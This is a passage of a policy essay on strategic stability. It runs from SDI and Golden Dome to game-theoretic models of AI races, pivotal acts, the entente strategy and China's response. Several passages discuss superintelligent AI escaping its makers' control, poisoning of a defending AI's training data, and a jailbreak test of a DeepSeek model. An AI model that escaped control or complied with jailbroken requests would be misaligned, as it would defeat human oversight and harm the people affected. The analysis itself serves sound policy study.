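As an invented example, suppose a rival can add a warhead for $10 million and the leader can stop it for $5 million. If the rival spends $1 billion on 100 warheads, the leader can stop them all for $500 million. The rival has wasted its money, and the defense passes the test.

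Now suppose the rival adds ten decoys to each warhead, at $200,000 apiece, and the defense cannot tell them from the warhead. Each warhead with its decoys costs the rival $12 million, but the leader has to shoot at all 11 objects, which costs $55 million. The same interceptors fail the test, and the rival has a strong incentive to build.

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger disliked the test because the first part of any system has large fixed costs. If the leader must spend $20 billion on satellites and radars before buying 100 interceptors, those interceptors cost an average of $205 million each, even though the next one costs only $5 million. A hostile critic could use the average to reject any first deployment.

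*Memorandum From William Tobey and Steven Steiner*, a 1987 note by two White House staff members, accepted this complaint but warned that dropping the test would leave SDI open to the charge of encouraging more Soviet missiles. Tobey and Steiner were reviewing a Pentagon plan for 210 satellites with ten interceptors each and up to 1,000 interceptors on the ground, at an estimated $32 billion to $60 billion. They were less satisfied with the plan's half-page answer on survivability, which left out the possibility that the Soviet Union could reprogram ballistic missiles to attack the satellites.

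SDI's strongest supporters thought the test was meant to sabotage the program. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, quotes retired general Daniel Graham as saying its purpose was "to kill—not to enhance" the program's prospects. William Burns, a general who had worked with Nitze, replied that it was meant to kill only an imprudent early deployment. In *Memorandum From the Undersecretary of Defense for Policy*, Ikle complained that the defenses had to be cost-effective against countermeasures "we have only imagined".

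Ikle was right that nobody can accurately price a weapon that does not exist yet. But a planner who leaves out future decoys for that reason will approve a defense that the rival can beat once it has them. A more serious weakness is that the test assumes both sides are equally willing to spend. A rival that fears for its survival may keep building warheads even when each one costs more than the interceptor that stops it.

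### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered another US attempt at a shield against missiles from major powers as well as rogue states. Earlier administrations had designed the country's missile defense mainly against small arsenals such as North Korea's. On May 20, 2025, Trump presented the plan, called Golden Dome, which would include interceptors in space, cost about $175 billion and be ready in roughly three years.

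Stone (2026), in *A response to the opponents of space-based interceptors in Golden Dome*, argues that the missile threat is now real and that the United States may finally have the technology and political will to meet it. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) warns that Golden Dome would be nearly unaffordable and could cause an arms race without providing the promised protection. Lamb and Grego (2026) also oppose the system in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*.

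The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a narrower purpose for Golden Dome than Trump's original order did. A decapitation attack is meant to kill a country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. A shield limited to stopping such attacks would leave Russia able to retaliate on a large scale, but Russian planners would still have to consider what the same interceptors could do after an American first strike.

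China and Russia objected before the May announcement, calling the plan "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement on May 8, 2025. They also accused the United States of rejecting the link between offensive and defensive weapons, much as Andropov had 42 years earlier. After Trump's presentation, China's Foreign Ministry urged him to abandon the project. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder, calling it a sovereign matter for the United States. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to respect the limits of New START, the last treaty restricting the two largest nuclear arsenals, for a year after it expired in February 2026. He added that American interceptors in space could undo the offer.

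It is harder to say what either country has built in response. China was digging large fields of missile silos by 2021, and the Pentagon estimated that it had more than 600 nuclear warheads by mid-2024, up from the low 200s in 2020. In October 2025, Russia tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, which could both avoid missile defenses. Putin had unveiled them in 2018 and presented them as an answer to America's 2002 withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

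None of these programs began because of Golden Dome, although it gives both governments another reason to continue them. A response specific to Golden Dome may take longer. Reagan's speech came more than two years before the first Soviet package, and the same interval after Trump's announcement would end in September 2027.

### What carries over to AI defenses

A leader that announced a buildup of AI defenses would resemble Reagan in three ways. It would describe to the rival's engineers what they had to defeat. It would promise a system that nobody had proved could work, and the rival's cautious planners might prepare as if it would. The rival's arms makers would have good reason to encourage them, as the Soviet industry did despite Velikhov's doubts. And if the AI defenses included missile shields, or surveillance that could find submarines, they would threaten the rival's ability to retaliate,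 whatever the leader intended.

The most important difference from the Soviet case is speed. Soviet leaders could design countermeasures without building them because American engineers also needed decades to build the defense. Superintelligent AI services might find and fix a weakness in a defense in weeks, so a rival could not count on building its countermeasure later. It might build several kinds in advance and hide them, since the leader could design against any that it discovered. Interceptors, satellites and missiles would still take time to manufacture, though perhaps less than now, so the difference should be greatest in software.

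Cyber defense could pass Nitze's test, which missile defense has struggled with. Once programmers have repaired a flaw, they can copy the repair to another million computers for almost nothing. Attackers can copy their code just as cheaply, but the copies don't work on repaired computers. The rival would then put its money into attacking targets that are expensive to protect, such as power lines, airspace or people's lungs, so a leader would need to apply the test to each kind of defense separately.

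SDI offered nothing to neutral countries and threatened the Soviet Union's main means of defending itself. Some AI defenses would help nearly everyone, as the repairs found with Mythos help Chinese users of the same software. A rival that prepared to break such defenses would threaten many countries besides the leader, and might have to leave the weaknesses it planned to exploit in its own systems to keep them secret. A rival working to defeat a missile shield over the leader's territory alone would face neither problem.

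### What a rival would build

A buildup against AI defenses would probably begin with nuclear weapons, because the rival already knows how to make them. It wouldn't have to be large. In the earlier illustration, a surprise attack left the rival with 100 of its 600 warheads, and the shield stopped them all. If the rival hid another 50 where the leader couldn't find them, 50 would get through, and few governments would start a war expecting that. The rival would also want more submarines and mobile launchers, gliding warheads, and command networks that no outside computer could reach.

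The rival would aim other weapons at the defenses themselves. It could prepare to destroy satellites, jam sensors or flood them with decoys. It could collect unpatched software flaws, or tamper with the data and chips used to train the defending AI. It could also target the data centers and power stations the defense depended on. A defense that ran in a few large buildings would fail Nitze's survivability condition.

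The most dangerous part of a buildup would be a search for weapons the defenders had not thought of. A frightened rival would have reason to run Drexler's design contests for itself and keep the winning attacks. Its laboratories might then produce the kind of weapon the defenses were meant to stop. The rogue actors those defenses were aimed at could steal it, or someone could release it by accident.

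A rival facing a pivotal act would have much less time for such a buildup. The Soviet Union needed more than four years from Reagan's speech to approve its main countermeasures, and about seven to flight-test a glider. If the leader were two years from acting, the rival could do little except rearrange the forces it already had. It could send more submarines to sea, disperse its launchers, keep missiles ready to fire at the first warning, or let local commanders launch if they lost contact with the capital. These measures are quick and fairly cheap, but the last two make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

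The rival might also not know what to build. Reagan described a shield against missiles, and Soviet engineers could work out how to get past one. But a leader planning a pivotal act could announce the goal and keep the method secret. Burying data centers might protect chips from bombs but not from microscopic machines that came in through the air vents. Unless the announcement came many years before the act, the rival would probably do better to spend its money on sabotage or its own AI program than on missiles that would be finished too late.

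## How an announcement changes the race to superintelligence

A rival that invests in its own AI program can speed it up by buying chips and hiring engineers, or by skipping tests and ignoring warning signs. Models of an AI race are mostly about skipped tests. A race in this sense is a competition in which each side gives up safety for speed, so the term excludes competition between developers who hurry but still test everything.

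### What losing costs

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a rival can race or develop carefully. Racing cuts its chance of losing to the leader by 30 percentage points, but adds 10 points to the chance of a disaster that would harm everyone. The rival values that disaster at minus 200, so the extra risk lowers the expected value of racing by 20.

If the leader has announced a pivotal act, losing the race lowers the rival's payoff by 100. Racing then gains the rival 30, which is enough to make it race. If the leader has announced defenses that it will share, losing lowers the rival's payoff by only 20. Racing then gains 6, which is too little, and the rival does better to be careful. The two choices are equally good when losing lowers the payoff by about 67. If the rival suspects that the defenses are really a bid for control, which would lower its payoff by the full 100, it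 should race once it thinks this is more than about 58 percent likely.

An announcement can also change how far behind the rival believes it is and how much danger it thinks its own haste would add:

| Situation | Gain from racing | Cost of racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act | 30 | 20 | Race |
| Shared defense | 6 | 20 | Be careful |
| Pivotal act, with the leader so far ahead that racing helps by only 10 points | 10 | 20 | Be careful |
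| Pivotal act, but the rival now thinks racing adds 20 points of risk | 30 | 40 | Be careful |
| Shared defense, but the leader is already so reckless that the rival's haste adds only 2 points | 6 | 4 | Race |

The last row shows that a friendly announcement may not be enough if the leader is visibly cutting corners on safety, because the rival then gives up little safety by doing the same.

### Enmity and information

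Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

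A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an *e* of 1 considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. To overtake, the follower must set its safety at least 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, overtaking is worth at most *s* − 0.2 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). So the follower will stay behind only if *s* is no higher than 0.2 divided by *e*. When *e* is 0.25, the leader can set its safety as high as 0.8 without being overtaken, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. That chance rises to 60 percent when *e* is 0.5 and to 80 percent when *e* is 1.

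Announcing a pivotal act frightens the rival and pushes its enmity towards 1. The leader must then drop precautions to stay ahead while it is building the system it plans to trust with the act. Promising to share defenses lowers the rival's enmity and lets the leader take more time.

The model's less obvious result concerns information. The following chances of disaster come from its formulas for two teams, in a case where the largest possible gap in capability is worth as much as dropping every precaution:

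| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and two teams that know they are nearly level push each other into taking them. Teams that do not know how capable they or their rivals are cannot tell when a risk would help them. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the race is safest when no team has this information, though they add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

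Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, revise this result. They find that states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, and harder when they learn that they are close. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, similarly expect a trailing state to cut corners on safety when it is highly hostile to the leader and not far behind. They expect a moderately hostile or weak trailing state to avoid the risky technology unless it catches up.

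If the leader promises to act "when we are ready" and gives evidence of a huge lead, the rival may give up racing and turn to sabotage or talks. If the evidence suggests a lead of a few months, the same promise would encourage the rival to sprint. In "Racing Toward Clarity", a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. The models suggest that clarity about the size of the lead would help only if the lead were large.

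### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

The model by Armstrong and colleagues explains how much safety the teams give up, but not why a government would start to hurry. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models that decision. Two countries each choose, once and at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The winner receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

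A country that accelerates against a careful opponent therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. If the loss is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which each does better by matching the other's pace, whether the other is being careful or accelerating.

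The rival in the opening example faces this choice, with *x* at 0.2 and *c* at 20. A pivotal act makes the gap between winning and losing 100, which puts the rival in a prisoner's dilemma. Shared defense cuts the gap to 20 and turns the dilemma into a coordination game, which makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The result depends on the assumption that both countries face all of the shared danger as soon as one accelerates, so the other country's haste adds none. A rival that believes the leader is already hurrying has no reason to hold back, even if losing the race would do it very little harm. Abraham and colleagues therefore put great weight on verification that would let each country see that the other was keeping to a careful pace.

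In a version of the model with many rounds, the timing of the announcement also matters. AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries collect smaller benefits from AI in the meantime. In the pivotal act example, the rival's net temptation to accelerate is 10. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, a careful pace can last as long as it gives the rival about 1.1 more in benefits each year than accelerating would. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference must be 10. In this example, a leader that says it is nearly ready raises the extra benefit the rival needs about ninefold, even if the stakes stay the same.

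### Adding sabotage

In Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND researcher, Philip Root, models a competition in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. They would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that might come from AGI breakthroughs, and each addition makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

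A pivotal act is a wonder weapon with a declared target, so announcing one would increase the loser's loss in this model too. Root's result also casts doubt on whether rivals will learn restraint from repeated dealings. Repetition can help in the model by Abraham and colleagues because a country that hurries can expect the other to hurry from then on. It may help much less when the countries can also use the time to damage each other's programs.

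### When fear of disaster leads to a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a more hopeful conclusion because, in its model, a disaster can be far worse for a state than defeat. Two states, which may differ in capability, each choose to race or pause. A safe victory is worth 1. The loser's loss ranges from 0, if it shares fully in the benefits, to 1, if the winner takes everything. The harm from losing control of the AI has no upper limit.

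For two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence can be built, the paper's formulas give these results:

| Cost of disaster, relative to a safe victory | Loser loses everything | Loser loses one-fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both may race or both may pause, depending on trust |
| 1.5 | Both race | Both pause |
| 5 | Both may race or both may pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
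| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

The paper calls the condition in which both race "Preemption", the one that depends on trust "Trust", and the one in which both pause "Safe Harmony". In another, "Subversion", the leader pauses out of caution and a trailing state races to overtake it. For example, if the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, and a disaster is twice as bad as a victory is good, the leader pauses whatever the rival does. The rival races if the winner takes everything, but pauses too if losing is less than about two-thirds as bad as winning is good. A leader that wants to slow down therefore has a strong reason to make losing less bad for its rivals.

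Pausing is attractive in this model partly because a state that pauses can still win, and its AI is then completely safe. A pause therefore has some chance of preventing disaster even if the opponent races. The assumption of complete safety is optimistic, since a careful developer may also fail to solve alignment. If careful development were only somewhat safer, fear of disaster would do less to stop a race.

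Doubt about whether superintelligence is achievable also makes it easier for the states to agree to pause. If the loser of the race loses everything, greater doubt lowers the severity of disaster at which both can agree to pause from about 1.6 to 0.8. A leader that announces a pivotal act also reveals its confidence that the technology will work, which removes some of this doubt.

The leader's explanation could have the opposite effect. To justify a pivotal act, the leader would have to argue that uncontrolled AI might kill everyone, and a rival that believed this would consider a disaster worse than it had before. But the rival would hear this argument from a state that had just threatened to take away its AI program, and might suspect a trick to make it slow down.

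### When fear of disaster makes no difference

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a rival that believed the warning would race. In his model, two players are ready to deploy AGI and each must decide whether to deploy first. The first to deploy wins nearly everything if the AGI is safe, but both suffer equally if it is unsafe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe. The first player to deploy it loses 10 by deploying and gains 100 if it is safe, and every player loses 1,000 in a disaster. Going first is then worth 80 − 200 − 10, or −130. Following is worth −200, because the follower gets no prize and faces the same 20 percent chance of disaster. Each player therefore wants to go first, although it expects to be worse off than if nobody deployed. If each player would instead lose 10,000 in a disaster,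 going first is worth −1,930 and following −2,000, so going first is still better by 70.

Tan calls this the cancellation effect because the harm from a disaster appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The "suicide region" is his term for the conditions in which players deploy despite expecting a loss. The region grows as the disaster gets worse, because players expect a loss from deploying in more cases while their incentive to go first stays the same. For the same reason, he expects a limited AI accident, or "warning shot", to do little to stop a race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs. Nuclear deterrence is different because a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive.

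All this assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy. If both would wait, waiting is worth 0 in the example, and no sensible player would accept minus 130 instead. Tan acknowledges that his model differs in this way from the one by Abraham and colleagues. He says theirs describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. Announcing a pivotal act would help persuade a rival that the race had begun and that the leader would not wait.

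The cancellation also requires the players to think their systems are equally safe. If each trusts its own system more, each sees the other deploying as the worst outcome, and a larger disaster gives both more reason to hurry. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium". It could hurry both a leader that considers itself humanity's best hope and a rival that thinks the leader's plan is reckless. But the effect reverses for a rival that trusts the leader's system more than its own. If the rival thinks the leader's AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its own 70 percent, it values going first at minus 240 and following at minus 200, so it waits. An announcement backed by convincing safety work could therefore slow a rival down, even under Tan's assumptions.

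One of Tan's remedies is for the leader to share the benefits of winning. In the example, the temptation to go first disappears only once the follower expects about 44 percent of the benefits, and the follower would have to believe that the leader would still share them after winning. Tan also considers monitoring, which would calm the players while AGI was distant but could set off a sprint when one of them saw that the other was about to finish.

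*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain closer to shared defense, in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the trailing state agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. The pact can be self-enforcing because each side does better by keeping it. But when technological dominance would bring large rewards, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small. The leader's best chance to offer such a bargain may therefore come well before it is ready to build superintelligence.

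### Do governments reason like this?

The obvious objection to all these models is that heads of government seldom multiply probabilities by payoffs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* concedes that states are not single decision makers. An American administration also has to win elections every four years, which can favor policies that harm the country later. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and view of the risks, but recognize that real governments may differ on both. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted by Rendall and colleagues, doesn't allow for a disaster in which everyone loses.

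The objection is strongest against precise thresholds, such as the prediction that a government will start racing when the loss passes 67. But making defeat worse encourages racing in all the models, and a government can feel that pressure without a formula. Fear of a shared disaster slows the race in some models but not in others, depending mainly on what each side expects the other to do. A leader can therefore be fairly confident that threatening to shut down its rivals will make them hurry, but much less confident that warning them about extinction will make them stop.

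### Whether a state can decline to race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They start with the payoffs that someone who favors racing might assume, and then revise them:

| Payoffs to one state | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
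| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A mutual race becomes less valuable because solving alignment would address only some of the dangers. People could still use an obedient AI to seize power, a frightened state could start a preventive war, and societies could break down under rapid change or gradually hand control to machines. A race also leaves less time for safety research. If development is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

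A state has less to gain from racing alone because a decisive strategic advantage may require a lead of many model generations, which would be hard to keep. A trailing state could steal the leader's model or train its own on the leader's outputs, so a rival that chose not to race would not necessarily be helpless.

By the final row, the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates too. But a state that holds back alone still gets 0, the worst payoff in the table. The claim that a state can safely decline to race therefore depends on its influence over the other side. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that no state is certain to race, and that when one state races, it helps convince the other that it must race too. A state that holds back can also use deterrence or offer an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum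 saw no true AGI race in 2025, citing limited government investment and the movement of researchers between countries. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence.

The payoffs in the final row can show how much it matters whether one state's choice influences the other's, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact numbers. If the other state decides independently, holding back is better when the chance that it will race is below two-thirds. If racing would make the other state certain to race too, holding back is better when the chance that it will race anyway is below 80 percent.

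Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its opponent is certain to race regardless, because they consider that situation unrealistic. An announced pivotal act would make it much more realistic, since the leader can carry out its threat only by building superintelligence first. On the numbers above, a rival that was 90 percent sure the leader would race regardless should race too, unless it thought a mutual race was so likely to end in extinction that defeat would be better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave that possibility open.

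## Plans for a democratic lead in AI and China's response

A leader can convince its rivals that it will race whatever they do, even without threatening to shut anyone down. The *entente strategy* comes close to doing so. In this plan, a coalition of democracies secures a lead in advanced AI and then offers others the technology's benefits on certain conditions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic described it in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He does not speak for any government, but he runs one of the leading AI companies, and China has had two years to respond.

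### What the coalition would do

The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the strategy, quotes its central passage in *The Hopium Wars*. The coalition needs a clear lead in powerful AI, even if the lead is only temporary. It would proceed in five steps:

1. Secure its own supply of chips and build more powerful AI quickly.
2. Block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them.
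3. Use AI to gain "robust military superiority".
4. Offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries if they support its efforts to promote democracy.
5. Isolate the remaining adversaries until they would do better to accept the same offer and stop competing.

The strategy ends with the leader's rivals out of the race, as a pivotal act does, but it proceeds gradually and lets other countries share the results, as Drexler's defenses do. The coalition would keep chips from its rivals without destroying anyone's data centers, and would expect the rivals to give up once they could no longer win.

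Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand. *The Manhattan Trap* cites that phrase and the call for military superiority as clear reasons for China and Russia to fear for their security. In 1991 the Soviet Union collapsed and its Communist Party lost power, so the comparison is unlikely to reassure Chinese leaders.

The offer also has a commitment problem. An adversary would have to stop competing to receive the benefits, and afterward it could not make the coalition keep providing them. Gorbachev had similar doubts about Reagan's offer to share missile defenses, and Beijing has as much reason to doubt a coalition that refuses to sell it chips.

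### Later versions

Since 2024, Amodei and Anthropic have put more weight on holding China back and less on the offer. In a *Wall Street Journal* article, Amodei (2025) urged the incoming Trump administration to establish a historic advantage and called for strong export controls. After an AI summit in Paris the next month, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead and that authoritarian countries must not gain global military dominance through AI. Preventing authoritarian dominance is a milder aim than military superiority, because it would be met if neither side dominated.

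Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security, was blunter when he testified to a Senate subcommittee that December. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He said that the Chinese Communist Party does not want to coexist with the United States in technology, and that America and its allies should keep the largest lead they can.

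Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) contrasts two futures. In the one Anthropic prefers, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind and China puts them to use faster. To reach the first, *2028* recommends that the US government stop chip smuggling, prevent Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in foreign data centers, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. It also recommends promoting American AI abroad and acting against "distillation", in which Chinese developers use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them.

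According to the paper, an overwhelming American lead would deter aggression and give Washington leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance. The paper supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but it no longer describes what China would receive for giving up the competition. Anthropic published it while Trump was visiting China, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* (2026) points out.

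Other organizations have made similar proposals. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that no single democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure, and that a coalition should pool its land, power, capital and supply chains. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended building AGI through a program like the Manhattan Project. But the US government has not followed the strategy consistently. In January 2026 it moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Chinese analysts had to decide whether the essays or the chip sales better reflected American intentions.

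### Why supporters think a lead is safer

Supporters of a democratic lead doubt that democracies could end the competition by withdrawing from it. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, because the technology is too valuable for them to give up and nobody has a way to enforce a halt.

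They also fear that an authoritarian lead would do lasting harm. Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish their opponents. *2028* argues that powerful AI could remove this need and allow repression on a far greater scale. The paper adds that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos first, the Communist Party would have been the first to use it to break into foreign networks. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who severely criticizes the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, grants that this claim has some merit, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might oblige a company to tell the government first, though he notes that the rules are ambiguous.

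A third argument is that a close race makes everyone less careful, as several of the formal models predict. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In an American government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models.

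Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would be safer. A lead improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time to be careful. If the coalition is 18 months ahead and spends 12 of them on testing, its lead shrinks to six months, but in the future *2028* presents as preferable, the lead keeps growing. Amodei has since proposed ways to slow development, but the strategy doesn't specify how much of the lead the coalition should give up.

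### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Tegmark thinks the entente would fail even if the coalition won. In an arms race, the winner ends up better off than the loser, but he calls the competition to build AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one finishes. He thinks this because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He expects that a Western sprint would almost certainly lead China to sprint too, and that both sides would cut corners on safety.

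Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He argues that a company claiming to have a plan it must keep from competitors would be lying, because if a competitor built AGI first, the company would be much better off if that AGI were under control.

Instead of the entente, Tegmark wants countries to develop "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for specific goals. Each government would set safety standards for its own companies, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. AGI developers would have to provide numerical evidence of safety, much as jet engine makers must show that failures are extremely rare. Tegmark expects governments to do this out of self-interest, after which the United States and China would have good reason to press other countries to follow.

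One reader replied that the disagreement is about whether people should worry more about losing control of AI or about permanent authoritarian rule. He guessed that Amodei puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent, and the chance of permanent authoritarianism, if nobody acts to prevent it, at 50 to 75 percent. Someone with those beliefs could reasonably accept some extra danger from AI to prevent authoritarianism. But for that reasoning to work, the estimate for catastrophe has to apply to a world in which both sides are racing, and Tegmark thinks racing is what makes catastrophe so likely.

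Tegmark's alternative also depends on Beijing seeing the danger as he does. A government that thought AGI was controllable or decades away would have no selfish reason to forbid it. Another reader of the post observed that the winning move is therefore to reach an agreement, not just to stay out of the race.

### Katzke and Futerman's trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept the usual assumptions of people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence, and argue that those assumptions are themselves reasons not to race. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act to survive. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely humans are to lose control of AI.

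Under those assumptions, China has good reason to attack an American project, as in MAIM. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid that risk. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would not need to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but China could watch its energy use, construction and researchers. Or China might hold off because it expects to win, but it would expect that only if the race were so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

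The United States loses its lead if Chinese spies can steal American models, but China has more reason to attack if they cannot. The policies in *2028* would push China towards the second situation, because they aim to stop its developers from using smuggled chips, foreign data centers and distillation to keep up.

An AI that could defeat every army would also be a mortal danger to its makers if it escaped their control. Katzke and Futerman think it would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities improved extremely fast, because other states could otherwise keep pace or intervene. But fast improvement would leave researchers very little time to develop new ways to control it.

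Even an obedient superintelligence might end American democracy. The few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the army that it gave the country over its enemies. If the government ran the project quickly and in secret, the public would have little chance to limit their power. Amodei recognizes the danger and argues, according to The Decoder, that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This is a good principle, but the people Katzke and Futerman worry about would be powerful enough to ignore it.

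A government could still decide to race. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore races, accepting a 10 percent risk to avoid a 20 percent one. Holding back becomes the better choice if an agreement can reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent, or if war and domestic tyranny together add more than 10 percentage points to the risk of racing.

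Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement is achievable because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI, which would make compliance fairly easy to verify. Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" argument suggests inspection would be much harder.

A supporter of the entente could answer that the strategy does not depend on a decisive advantage. *2028* describes a continuing contest and says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. But an advantage too small to frighten China may also be too small to make it stop competing. Amodei's original version depends on adversaries concluding that they cannot win, and an adversary close to that conclusion has the reasons to attack that Katzke and Futerman describe.

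### What Chinese officials and state media have said

So far, Chinese replies to these texts have mostly been accusations about money and containment. In June, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily answered *2028* with *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), which accused Anthropic of trying to belittle Chinese companies, get Washington to restrict its competitors and win customers abroad. The article recommended that Anthropic lower its prices. In late August, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, wrote that people had come to associate Anthropic with "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony".

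Castillo and Chan report that the state-run *Global Times* dismissed Amodei's September call for a slowdown as a Cold War playbook. China's Commerce Ministry had recently accused the United States of seeking an AI monopoly, though it was responding to American charges of distillation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society said Beijing might ask what cooperation would consist of if Washington wants help with safety while restricting China's access to computing power.

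None of this proves that Chinese leaders feel safe. State media write partly to influence foreigners, and a government that did fear an American bid for dominance might prefer to talk about greed. Anthropic suspects a similar motive when Chinese officials call export controls futile. It also quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who seemed genuinely alarmed, though by the Mythos model rather than by a strategy paper. He compared the American side's new weapon to a Gatling gun and China's to swords.

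Beijing also kept negotiating. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use that term, though Xinhua's announcement called the subject artificial intelligence. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) concluded that the meeting left the competition over technology unresolved.

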